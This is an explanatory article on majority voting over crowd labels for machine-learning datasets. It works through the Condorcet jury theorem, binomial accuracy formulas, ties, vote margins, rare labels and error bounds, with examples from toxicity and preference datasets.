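# Majority Voting over Crowd Labels: How Accuracy Depends on the Number of Labellers and Their Individual Accuracy

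## What is a crowd label, and why take a majority vote?

Many computer systems learn from labelled examples. To build a filter for abusive comments, engineers collect thousands of comments, label each one "abusive" or "not abusive", and let a program adjust itself until its answers match the labels. A crowd label is a label supplied by one member of a large pool of contributors. These are usually people paid small amounts to do small jobs online, but increasingly they are language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Any single contributor can be wrong, so the requester (whoever orders the labels) often asks several contributors the same question and takes a majority vote, keeping the answer that most of them give.

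### One comment, five answers

Suppose the question is whether a comment under a news article is abusive, yes or no. The comment is the item, and each person or model that answers is a labeller. Before anyone answers, the requester must define "abusive". Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, describe the usual practice in machine learning and the social sciences. A team writes a scheme that defines each label and gives examples of borderline cases, trains the labellers on it, and sometimes revises it after a trial round. Several labellers then judge the same items separately. The team measures how often the labellers agree and settles disagreements by vote or discussion.

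Crowdsourcing platforms handle much of this in software. The best-known was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) describes how a job ran there. The requester posted a form with questions, set the payment, and chose how many different accounts should fill in each form. The requester could also restrict the job to workers who had passed a short test or had a good enough record. Workers picked the jobs they wanted, and the requester approved the results afterwards.

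Suppose five labellers judge whether the comment is abusive and answer yes, yes, no, yes, no. The number of labels for the item, n, is five. "Yes" wins by three votes to two, a margin of one. The aggregated label, which is the single label that goes into the dataset, is therefore "abusive". If the comment is abusive, the aggregated label is correct even though two labellers were wrong.

Individual accuracy, p, is the probability that one labeller gives an item the correct label. A labeller with p = 0.8 gets four in five comments right over the long run. Aggregate accuracy, q, is the probability that the aggregated label is correct. The requester pays for n labellers per item and wants a high q. With five labellers, the majority vote is wrong only if at least three of them mislabel the same comment. If their errors are independent, the binomial formula gives the exact probability of this.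 Analysts usually choose an odd n to avoid ties.

Requesters estimate a labeller's accuracy, p, with gold items, whose correct label they already know, because a single vote doesn't reveal it. In *HPSv3* (2025), a project on human preferences between images, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs of images. Other labellers could join only after choosing correctly on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set.

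Real projects rarely follow the textbook scheme exactly. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses 1.25 million news comments from the Civil Comments archive. Labellers chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", and a comment counts as toxic when at least half of its labellers picked one of the two toxic options. About two thirds of the comments have four labellers, so a two-to-two split is possible, and the rule counts it as toxic. Under this rule, 7.6% of the comments are toxic.

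### Where the labels go, and how many requesters buy

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing published between 2018 and 2025. Most of the tasks were done to build a dataset or judge a model's output. A few measured how well people perform, for comparison with models.

A wrong label in a training set pulls the program towards a wrong answer. In a test set, it causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, and enough such labels can make a worse program score higher than a better one. When labellers judge model output, they often compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then tune a chatbot to score highly on it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers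 which use labels to evaluate models give fewer details about the labellers than papers which build datasets. Papers mentioned training the labellers for only 18.7% of all the tasks. Some labellers may have been trained without the paper saying so, but the missing details leave a reader with little basis for estimating p.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a major dataset that NVIDIA released in March 2025, required three to five independent labels for each comparison of two model answers. It contains 40,476 comparisons, labelled by more than 6,400 people. Each labeller gave a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Instead of taking a plain majority vote, the team averaged the three scores that agreed best and rounded the result. If even those three differed by more than two points, the team dropped the comparison.

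Three labels per item is a common choice elsewhere too. The toxicity dataset *ToxiREX* (2026) has three labellers per comment. Most comparisons in *SpeechCritic* (2026), a benchmark for judging synthetic speech, also have three labels, but the team bought 20 labels each for 30 of them to check whether a larger panel would reach the same verdict as three people. MultiPref, another collection of comparisons between model answers, has four labels per item, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, and the image pairs in *HPSv3* have 9 to 19. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) found that 48 of 135 hate-speech and abuse datasets settle disagreements by simple majority, 27 bring in additional labellers, and nine discard the disputed items.

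### Why not pay one expert?

Crowd labels are cheap, which is the obvious reason to collect several for each item. Snow and colleagues (2008) collected 21,690 labels on Mechanical Turk for $25.82. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, also consider the cost of preparing each item. To train a program that recognises when two web pages describe the same product, somebody must first extract the product information from both pages and line it up. After that, another label for the same pair costs little and makes it less likely that a wrong label will waste the money spent on preparation.

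Experts also make mistakes. Geiger and colleagues cite an error rate of 3 to 5% for practising radiologists, and ask whether several of them should label each image in a training set. Sheng and colleagues quote a survey of five experts in which no two agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses. If only one expert labels an item, a mistake can't be detected from the dataset, whereas a three-to-two vote at least shows that the item is doubtful.

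Taking a majority vote over cheap labels cannot supply knowledge that none of the labellers has. Almost anyone can tell whether a product review is positive, but very few people can find a tumour on a scan. A project can use qualified labellers and still collect several labels per item. HelpSteer3-Preference required a relevant degree for labelling science questions and software engineering experience for labelling code, and it collected three to five labels for each of those items.

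There are both theoretical and practical reasons to combine answers by majority vote rather than by another method. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, report that simple majority rule is the best possible voting rule when voters err independently, all are equally competent and neither option is harder to recognise than the other. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which describes a protocol for labelling texts with eleven language models, uses the simple vote because it is easy to interpret and needs neither training data nor tuning. The paper also cites earlier studies in which the simple vote beat more elaborate statistical methods for groups of 10 to 20 fairly accurate labellers.

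### From Condorcet's jury to Mechanical Turk

The theory behind majority voting is much older than crowd labelling. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published an essay on the probability of decisions by majority vote. He considered a group whose members share a goal and disagree only about how to achieve it. The standard example today is a trial jury, whose members all want to convict the guilty and free the innocent but disagree about whether the defendant is guilty. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Condorcet jury theorem*, Condorcet assumed two options and voters who each have the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly, independently of one another. It follows that the majority is more likely to be right than the minority, and that its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

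This result is now called the Condorcet jury theorem, and political philosophers have used it mainly to defend democracy. Dietrich and Spiekermann separate its claim that larger groups do better than smaller ones from its claim that huge groups are almost never wrong. They accept the first claim but reject the second for almost every real application, because the premises that yield it do not all hold at once.

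Condorcet's theorem became useful to people who make datasets once they could cheaply buy opinions by the thousand. According to IEEE Spectrum, Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 after building an internal system for farming out work that is easy for people but hard for software, such as transcribing audio or captioning images. Two papers from 2008 brought majority voting into data labelling. Sheng and colleagues applied Condorcet's set-up to labellers, calling q "integrated quality", and tested the consequences by adding artificial errors to 12 existing datasets. Snow and colleagues bought ten labels per item from real workers on five language tasks, and found that on average four non-experts matched one expert at rating the emotion in headlines.

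Amazon shut the marketplace permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). By then, repeated labelling had long been used elsewhere too. For example, two specialist contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied the labellers for HelpSteer3-Preference.

### The four assumptions of the basic model

Sheng and colleagues, like Condorcet, start from a simple model, and the binomial formula for q depends on it. The model assumes that there are two possible labels, one of them correct, and that accuracy is the same for all labellers and all items. It also assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, meaning that, given the true label, one labeller's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Sheng and colleagues expected real labellers to violate most of these assumptions. Condorcet also required p to exceed one half,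 but the formula holds without that condition, which only determines whether extra votes help or hurt.

The abusive comment example does not quite fit the assumption of two labels with one correct answer. Civil Comments also let its labellers answer "hard to say", and the rule for merging the votes counts that answer as "not toxic". Dietrich and Spiekermann cite a generalisation of the theorem to more than two options, in which each voter need only be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The lack of a correct answer is a bigger problem. Wang, Caines and Hutchings observe that majority voting assumes that there is a correct label worth having and that agreement among labellers reveals it. If two readers disagree about an insult because they have different views of what counts as abuse, neither has made an error, and p has no clear meaning. Researchers often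 treat the crowd's own majority as the truth, as Yue and Vance do, so accuracy on such data measures agreement with other labellers.

The assumption of equal accuracy fails if one of the five labellers clicks through the comments without reading them. Snow and colleagues found that some workers were very accurate, others were careless, and a small number gave very noisy answers. Entry tests reduce these differences but don't remove them. The pass mark in *HPSv3* is 16 out of 20, which a labeller who is right 70% of the time would still reach about one time in four. In MultiPref, labellers differ by design, because two of the four labels come from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

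Accuracy also varies from item to item. Sarcasm, for example, is harder to label than a string of slurs. Yue and Vance show a smaller difference among comments that the crowd calls non-toxic. A single labeller flags 6% of those without the word "you" and 10% of those that use "you" or another second-person word at least four times. Accuracy can also differ between the two labels. Condorcet tacitly assumed that a juror is as likely to convict an innocent person as to free a guilty one, but labellers may not be equally likely to mislabel abusive and harmless comments.

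Varying difficulty also undermines independence, even when the labellers never communicate. Suppose that half of all abusive comments are plain insults, which each labeller recognises 95% of the time, and half are sarcastic, which each recognises 45% of the time. On average, a labeller misses 30% of the abusive comments. But a comment that one labeller has missed is probably sarcastic, so the chance that the next labeller also misses it rises to 51%. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the general point that labellers can be independent on a single item, because its difficulty is fixed, but they may then be wrong more often than right. Averaging over many items gives a respectable p, but the labellers are no longer independent.

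Other shared causes of error are easier to spot. Unclear instructions mislead everyone in the same direction. One person may also answer from several accounts. Snow and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk forbade this but could not rule it out. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) mentions a 2023 study in which up to 46% of the platform's workers used AI to do their jobs. If three of five labellers paste the comment into the same chatbot and copy its answer, the requester pays for five labels but gets only about three independent opinions.

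Language models make the problem worse, because different models can share a bias. Yue and Vance had seven of them label news comments, and all seven mistook direct address for toxicity. Anthropic's Claude Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you", and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. It labelled a friendly recommendation to read an article toxic, but changed the label when "you" was replaced with "they". A majority vote cancels errors that labellers make on different items, but these errors fall on the same comments, so a vote among the seven models would probably keep many of them.

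## How likely is the majority to be right?

If the four assumptions of the basic model hold, aggregate accuracy depends only on individual accuracy, p, and the number of labels per item, n.

### Three labellers

Suppose three people judge whether a comment is abusive. Each is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, so there are eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers. The majority is right in four of them: the one in which nobody errs, and the three in which exactly one person does. Because the labellers err independently, the probability of a pattern is the product of the three separate probabilities. All three are right with probability p³, and each pattern with a single error has probability p²(1 − p). Adding the four gives

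q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If three independent labellers are each right with probability p = 0.7, they vote 3–0 for the correct label with probability 0.343 and 2–1 for it with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability q = 0.784. The majority is wrong with probability 0.216, which is made up of 2–1 votes (0.189) and 3–0 votes (0.027) for the wrong label. Using three labels instead of one therefore cuts the error rate from 30% to about 22%.

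When the labellers' errors are not independent, multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed all 28 ways in which the errors of three programs can overlap when each program labels 6 out of 10 items correctly. Depending on the overlap, the majority gets from 4 to 9 of the 10 items right, compared with the 64.8% that the formula gives for independent programs with p = 0.6.

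### Any odd number of labellers

For larger crowds, write n as 2N + 1. N is then the largest number of wrong labels that a correct majority can survive: one out of three, two out of five, and so on. Sheng and colleagues give the general formula:

q = Σ C(n, i) · p^(n − i) · (1 − p)^i, summed over i = 0, 1, …, N.

Here i is the number of labellers who are wrong, and Σ means the sum of the terms for every i from 0 to N. The factor (1 − p)^i is the probability that i particular labellers are all wrong, and p^(n − i) is the probability that all the others are right. The binomial coefficient C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n labellers are wrong. It equals n! / (i! (n − i)!), where n! stands for n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For example, there are 5! / (2! 3!) = 120 / 12 = 10 ways for two labellers out of five to be wrong.

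With five labellers at p = 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.837, the sum of 0.168 for no errors, 0.360 for one error and 0.309 for two. *Crowd Labeling* (Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini, 2013), a survey of methods for merging labels, gives the same sum.

| Individual accuracy p | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 7 | n = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 | 0.267 |
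| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.733 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.901 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The majority's accuracy q depends heavily on each labeller's accuracy p. The majority vote of nine labellers with p = 0.6 is right less often than that of three with p = 0.7, and it takes nine with p = 0.7 to match a single labeller with p = 0.9. As n grows, q rises by smaller and smaller amounts if p is above one half, and falls if p is below one half.

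### Ties

An even number of labels can produce a tie. In an 1843 treatise now available in English (Cournot, *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*, 2019), Cournot explained that courts usually have an odd number of judges for this reason. Otherwise, they would have to give one judge a casting vote or call in more judges.

A requester can break ties by tossing a coin, but then adding one label to an odd number of labels doesn't improve accuracy. With two labellers, each independently right with probability p, both are right with probability p². They disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the coin picks the correct label in half of those cases, which adds p(1 − p). The total is p² + p(1 − p) = p, the accuracy of one labeller.

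Adding a fourth label to three does not improve accuracy if ties are broken fairly. The fourth label matters only if the first three split 2–1 and it goes against the majority, producing a tie. If the majority was wrong, the tie gives the comment an even chance of the correct label. At p = 0.7, this happens with probability 0.189 × 0.7 = 0.132. Equally often, the fourth labeller is wrong and reduces a correct majority to an even chance (0.441 × 0.3 = 0.132). The gain and loss cancel at every value of p because both probabilities equal 3p²(1 − p)². *Geometric vulnerability of democratic institutions against lobbying* (2017), which applies methods from physics to elections, extends the result to groups of every size, so that an even group with fair tie-breaking is exactly as accurate as the odd group with one fewer member.

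Other ways of handling ties can be less accurate than a coin toss. If four labellers with p = 0.7 vote and the requester counts every tie as a failure, q is 0.652, compared with 0.784 for a coin toss. Yue and Vance's rule counts a two-to-two split as toxic. With four labellers who are each right 70% of the time on toxic and non-toxic comments alike, it would label 92% of toxic comments correctly but only 65% of the others. Since about 92% of the comments are not toxic, overall accuracy would be about 67%, below a single labeller's 70%. Real labellers may well be more accurate, but the example shows that a tie-breaking rule should not favour the rare label unless the requester particularly wants to catch it.

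### Could another rule do better?

A requester could turn five labels into one in many other ways, such as following the first labeller or recording "abusive" only if four out of five say so. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that, under the basic model, no other method beats the simple majority. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove this for p above one half and two equally common labels, by comparing how probable the observed votes would be under each of the two possible truths.

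Five labellers, each with accuracy p = 0.7, answer yes, yes, no, yes, no. If the comment is abusive, three labellers were right and two were wrong, and this exact sequence had a probability of 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.0309. If the comment is harmless, two were right and three were wrong, and the probability was 0.7² × 0.3³ = 0.0132. The first probability is 2.33 times the second. Since abusive and harmless comments are equally common in this example, the comment is 2.33 times as likely to be abusive as harmless.

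For any set of votes, this ratio equals p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes. When p exceeds one half, p/(1 − p) is greater than 1, so the ratio is above 1 exactly when "yes" is ahead. The label with more votes is therefore always the more probable one, and a rule that sometimes chooses the other label will be wrong more often. The majority is still wrong in 30% of 3–2 votes at p = 0.7, but no other guess based on those votes would be right more often.

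The argument uses every assumption. If some labellers are more accurate than others, for example, their votes deserve more weight.

### Before the vote and after it

Before any labels arrive, a requester can expect the majority to be right with probability q, the aggregate accuracy. Once the votes are in, the requester also knows how the labellers split on each item, and can use this to calculate the probability that the majority is right about that item.

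With three labellers at p = 0.7, a 2–1 vote for the correct label has probability 0.441 and one for the wrong label has probability 0.189. The majority in a 2–1 vote is therefore right 0.441 / (0.441 + 0.189) = 70% of the time, the same as a single labeller. A 3–0 vote is right 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 93% of the time.

*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) attributes the general formula to Condorcet. When the two labels are equally common, the odds that the winning label is right are (p/(1 − p))^d, where d is the margin. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 3 correspond to a probability of 75%. Opposing votes cancel in pairs because one "yes" and one "no" have the same probability, p(1 − p), whichever label is true. This leaves d votes for the winning label, so a 2–1, 3–2 or 8–7 vote gives the same odds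 as a single label.

The table shows the resulting probability that the winner is right.

| Individual accuracy p | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.771 | 0.884 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.986 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.999 | over 0.999 |

Three labellers with p = 0.6 who all agree are right only 77% of the time. The table also shows that a second label helps the requester identify doubtful items, even though it doesn't raise accuracy. At p = 0.7, two matching labels are right 84.5% of the time, while two conflicting labels don't settle the answer.

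Aggregate accuracy is a weighted average of these figures. With five labellers at p = 0.7, 44% of items get a 3–2 vote, and the majority is right on 70% of them. Another 39% get a 4–1 vote, with the majority right on 93%, and the remaining 17% get a 5–0 vote, with the majority right on 99%. The average is 83.7%, the q in the first table. If a dataset records only the winning labels, its users can't tell which of the three groups an item belongs to.

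*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, September 2026) applies the same calculation to people who ask several AI systems one question. With 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right before the person sees any answers. If the advisers then split 8–6, the chance falls to 84.5%, the same as when two advisers agree, so it is reasonable to trust the majority less after seeing such a split.

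However, splits are common even when the majority is very reliable. Sasahara and colleagues count a panel as split if at least two advisers are on each side. With 20 advisers at p = 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel splits about 61% of the time. They also found that when p is below 0.8, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. At p = 0.7, this first happens with 14 advisers. In a large panel, each added adviser multiplies the chance of avoiding a split by about p, and the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(p(1 − p)). The two factors are equal at p = 0.8, and below that the chance of avoiding a split shrinks faster. The majority is often right even when the panel splits, so a split alone does not show that the vote has failed.

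### Confidence depends on knowing p

List compares a jury of 12 that votes 12–0 with a jury of 1,000 that votes 507–493. The margins are 12 and 14, so by the margin formula, the narrow majority is more likely to be right if p is the same in both juries. Most people find this hard to believe. At p = 0.6, the probability is 99.2% for the unanimous jury and 99.7% for the narrow majority.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes a value for p, and a 507–493 vote is evidence about p. If each of the 1,000 jurors were right 60% of the time, about 600 would vote for the correct verdict. A vote as close as 507–493, or a majority for the wrong verdict, would happen about once in a billion trials. Such a vote is therefore strong evidence that p on this question is much closer to one half. If p is 0.51, a 507–493 majority is right only 64% of the time.

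The same difficulty arises in ordinary labelling jobs, because a requester usually knows the labellers' average accuracy but not their accuracy on a particular item. Sasahara and colleagues compared two sets of questions on which 14 advisers had an average accuracy of 0.7. If p is 0.7 on every question, q is 93.8%. If half the questions have p = 0.51 and half have p = 0.89, q is only 76.5%, because the majority is almost always right on the easy questions but little better than chance on the hard ones. The effect is larger for close votes. Nearly every 8–6 split in the mixed set comes from a hard question, and by the binomial formula the winner of such a split is right about 52% of the time, compared with 84.5% when p is 0.7 on every question. A requester who puts average accuracy into the margin formula will therefore trust narrow majorities too much when difficulty varies.

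### Vote share is a different number

Under the basic model, confidence in the majority label depends on the margin of votes, not the proportion, so an 80% vote does not imply 80% confidence. At p = 0.7, a 4–1 majority is right 92.7% of the time and an 8–2 majority 99.4% of the time, although both have 80% of the votes. List concludes that if juries are required to reach more than a simple majority in order to be surer of the truth, the rule should set a minimum margin instead of a minimum proportion. A requester who wants 95% confidence from labellers with p = 0.7 needs a margin of at least four, however many labels that takes.

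In human crowds, vote share usually underestimates how likely the majority is to be right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority's vote share with its accuracy on 39 datasets labelled by people. The two differed by about 12 percentage points on average, and accuracy was mostly the higher. The formula explains this gap, because in a large crowd the share of correct votes settles near p while the majority's accuracy approaches 1. The two can agree only if the labellers are almost perfect, which Singer and colleagues prove for a broad class of voting rules.

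The pattern was different when language models replaced people. On a set of 800 questions about whether one text implies another, the gap between vote share and accuracy was 16.9 points for human labellers but only 1.5 points for a panel of language models. This is probably because models share mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. If so, vote share came close to accuracy because two errors offset each other, and there's no reason to expect that elsewhere. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that the vote share of language-model panels mostly understated their accuracy on trivia questions and school mathematics, but often overstated it on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The results also varied with whether the models answered separately or communicated with one another.

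Confidence calculated from a model of the labellers can instead be too high. The Dawid–Skene method estimates how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake, then combines the votes as if the mistakes were independent. On the same 800 questions, its confidence was off by 6.8 points for people and 8.9 for language models, and tended to be too high. The margin formula also assumes independence, so it will probably overstate confidence when labellers make the same mistakes, and requesters should check its figures against gold items.

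### When one label is rare

So far, we have assumed that the two labels are equally common. But toxic comments are rare, and a rare label needs a larger margin of votes to be as likely to be correct. List derives the correction, which is to multiply (p/(1 − p))^d by the prior odds, the odds that the label is correct before anyone votes.

Suppose 7.6% of comments are toxic, the proportion Yue and Vance report, and each labeller is right 80% of the time. The prior odds that a comment is toxic are 0.076 / 0.924, or about 1 to 12. If three labellers vote 2–1 for "toxic", the odds rise to about 1 to 3, so the comment is toxic only 25% of the time. If they vote 3–0 for "toxic", the probability that it is toxic is 84%. A 2–1 vote for "not toxic" is right 98% of the time.

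With three labellers at p = 0.8, the majority's overall accuracy q is 89.6%, but only 41% of the comments it calls toxic really are. Labelling every comment "not toxic" would be right 92.4% of the time, and calling a comment toxic only if all three labellers do would be right 95.6% of the time.

So the simple majority is not always the best rule. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is best exactly when each label's share of the items is larger than the labellers' error rate, 1 − p. A one-vote win, the narrowest possible, multiplies the odds in favour of the winning label by p/(1 − p), so the best rule overturns it if the prior odds against that label are greater than this. With p = 0.8, the simple majority is therefore the best rule for any balance between 20:80 and 80:20. With 7.6% toxic comments, it is the best rule only if p exceeds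 0.924.

"Best" here means the fewest errors in total, which may not be what the requester wants. The unanimity rule misses 49% of toxic comments, while the simple majority misses 10%. A team building an abuse filter might accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer toxic comments.

### When labellers miss one label more often

The margin formula also assumes that labellers recognise both labels equally well. Suppose they spot 60% of abusive comments and correctly pass 90% of harmless ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. A "yes" is then strong evidence, because it is six times as likely for an abusive comment as for a harmless one. A "no" is weaker evidence, because labellers often miss abuse, so one "no" does not cancel one "yes". If three labellers vote 2–1 for "not abusive", the comment is still slightly more likely to be abusive than harmless (54%).

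The simple majority of these three labellers is right 81% of the time on average over the two kinds of comment. Calling a comment abusive whenever at least one labeller does so raises that to 83%. List shows that when the two accuracies differ, confidence depends on the size of the crowd as well as on the margin. In this example, "abusive" is right 86% of the time after a single vote, 94% after a 2–1 vote and 98% after a 3–2 vote, although the margin is one in each case. Purificato and colleagues give the exact condition under which the simple majority remains the best rule. If the two labels are equally common, any difference between the two accuracies means that the simple majority is no longer the best rule once the crowd is large enough. A requester can check for a difference by measuring accuracy separately on gold items of each kind.

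## Why does each extra labeller add less, and how many are enough?

If labellers are each right 70% of the time, going from one label to three raises the majority's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, going from three to five raises it by 5.3, and going from five to seven raises it by 3.7, although each extra pair costs the same.

### What two more labels can change

Suppose n labellers have voted on a comment, with n = 2m + 1, and the requester buys two more labels, which keeps the number odd. Two more votes cannot overturn a lead of three or more. The result can change only if one label leads by a single vote, m + 1 to m, and both new votes go to the other label.

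This can do harm or good. The correct label is ahead by one with probability C(n, m) · p^(m + 1) · (1 − p)^m, and both new labellers are wrong with probability (1 − p)², which turns a right answer into a wrong one. The wrong label is ahead by one with probability C(n, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(m + 1), and both new labellers are right with probability p², which turns a wrong answer into a right one. Subtracting the harm from the good leaves

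gain = C(n, m) · (p(1 − p))^(m + 1) · (2p − 1).

The gain is positive whenever p exceeds one half, so each added pair of labels raises accuracy. The gains from the infinitely many pairs that could follow the first label sum to exactly 1 − p, so q rises from p towards 1. Shteingart and colleagues use the gain formula in this way to prove all of Condorcet's theorem.

A single label is a 1–0 vote, so the margin is always one. With more labels, one-vote margins become rarer, as this table for p = 0.7 shows.

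| Labels so far | Share of votes one apart | Gain from two more labels | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.084 | 0.784 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.053 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.037 | 0.874 |
| 7 | 32% | 0.027 | 0.901 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.021 | 0.922 |

Each gain in the table is 0.084 times the share of close votes, those where the two labels are one vote apart. In a close vote, the leading label is right with probability p, however many labellers have voted. At p = 0.7, two more labels correct a wrong result with probability 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147 and overturn a right one with probability 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063, a net gain of 0.084. A later pair of labels therefore helps as much as an earlier one when the vote is close, but close votes become rarer as labellers are added. The requester also pays for the pair on all the other items, where it can't change the result.

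Close votes become rarer as labellers are added because the correct label's average lead grows faster than the random variation around it. At p = 0.7, each label adds 0.4 votes to that average lead. After 25 labels, the lead averages 10 votes with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so a margin of one is unusual.

The formula also shows how quickly the gains shrink. The ratio of one pair's gain to the previous pair's is 2(2m + 3)/(m + 2) · p(1 − p), where m is the value for the earlier pair. Since 2(2m + 3)/(m + 2) is less than 4, the ratio is below 4p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1. At p = 0.7, the ratio starts at 0.63 and rises slowly towards 0.84, so the gains fall steeply at first and more gently later.

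The first eight extra labels give two thirds of the improvement that voting can bring when p = 0.7, but only one third when p = 0.6, because less accurate labellers need more votes to produce a clear majority.

### Where voting helps most

Going from one label to three raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This gain is zero at p = 0.5, because three people guessing at random do no better than one, and zero at p = 1, because there are no mistakes to correct. It peaks at p = ½ + 1/(2√3), or about 0.79, where it is 0.096.

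For later pairs, the individual accuracy at which the gain peaks moves towards one half. Setting the derivative of the gain to zero gives a peak at p = ½ + 1/(2√(n + 2)), which is 0.72 for the step from three labellers to five, 0.69 from five to seven and 0.65 from nine to 11. The peak moves because accurate labellers have already settled most items, while weaker ones still produce many close votes.

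Voting helps most when each labeller is right about three quarters of the time. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, had expected the largest gains when labellers are barely better than chance, since they make the most mistakes. But when they plotted the improvement over a single label from buying three, five or seven, all three curves peaked at a p between 0.73 and 0.79. By the exact formula, the largest improvements are 0.096 for three labels, 0.147 for five and 0.180 for seven. At p = 0.55, three labels add only 0.025. These figures are for the accuracy of the labels, and the accuracy of a program trained on them can follow a different pattern.

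If the requester instead counts the share of mistakes removed, voting helps most when the labellers are already good. Going from one label to three removes a fraction p(2p − 1) of the errors, which is 12% at p = 0.6, 28% at p = 0.7 and 72% at p = 0.9. This matters for a test set, because reducing the error rate from 10% to 2.8% may make it possible to tell two strong programs apart.

### How fast the error shrinks

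A short counting argument limits how often the majority can be wrong. With an odd number of labellers, exactly half of the 2^n possible patterns of right and wrong answers have a wrong majority. When p is above one half, the likeliest of these patterns has just one more wrong answer than right ones, and its probability is below (p(1 − p))^(n/2). Multiplying this by the number of patterns, 2^(n − 1), shows that the error is at most half of

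(4p(1 − p))^(n/2).

Textbooks usually reach this expression by a more general route, called Chernoff's method, and leave out the half. A looser bound is also common:

error ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

The looser bound follows from the tighter one because 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − 4(p − ½)², and 1 − x is at most e^(−x). *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) derives it as a special case of a bound for many ways of merging labels. That version allows labellers to differ in accuracy, as long as p is their average accuracy and exceeds one half.

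Both bounds imply that the error shrinks exponentially, and the tighter one has the right rate. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, prove that for large n the error of a majority vote falls as (4p(1 − p))^(n/2), apart from factors that change too slowly to affect the exponent. This fits the recurrence, because the remaining error is the sum of all the gains still to come, and each gain is eventually about 4p(1 − p) times the one before.

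Once each item has many labels, cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a fixed number of extra labels: about 113 at p = 0.6, 26 at p = 0.7, 10 at p = 0.8 and between four and five at p = 0.9. These numbers hold only if labellers make mistakes independently. If they share mistakes, extra labels eventually stop reducing the error.

### How many labels reach 95% or 99%?

A bound with the right rate can still be loose for small crowds. With 17 labellers at p = 0.7, the tighter bound in its usual form allows an error of 22.7%, but the true error is 4.0%. The next table gives the smallest odd n that reaches a target by the exact binomial sum and the n that each bound requires.

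| p | 95%: exact | 95%: (4p(1 − p))^(n/2) | 95%: exp(−2n(p − ½)²) | 99%: exact | 99%: (4p(1 − p))^(n/2) | 99%: exp(−2n(p − ½)²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67 | 147 | 151 | 133 | 227 | 231 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 35 | 39 | 31 | 53 | 59 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 21 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 15 |

The tighter bound gives roughly twice as many labels as necessary, and the looser one up to 3.7 times as many. Putting the half back lowers the figure for p = 0.6 and 95% from 147 to 113, which is still far above the exact 67. A requester choosing n is better off computing the sum, which takes one line in a spreadsheet. Bounds are useful for seeing how the requirement scales. The looser one shows that n grows roughly as 1/(p − ½)², so halving the distance between p and one half roughly quadruples the number of labels. The exact figures follow this pattern, rising from 17 to 67 and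 from 31 to 133 when p falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

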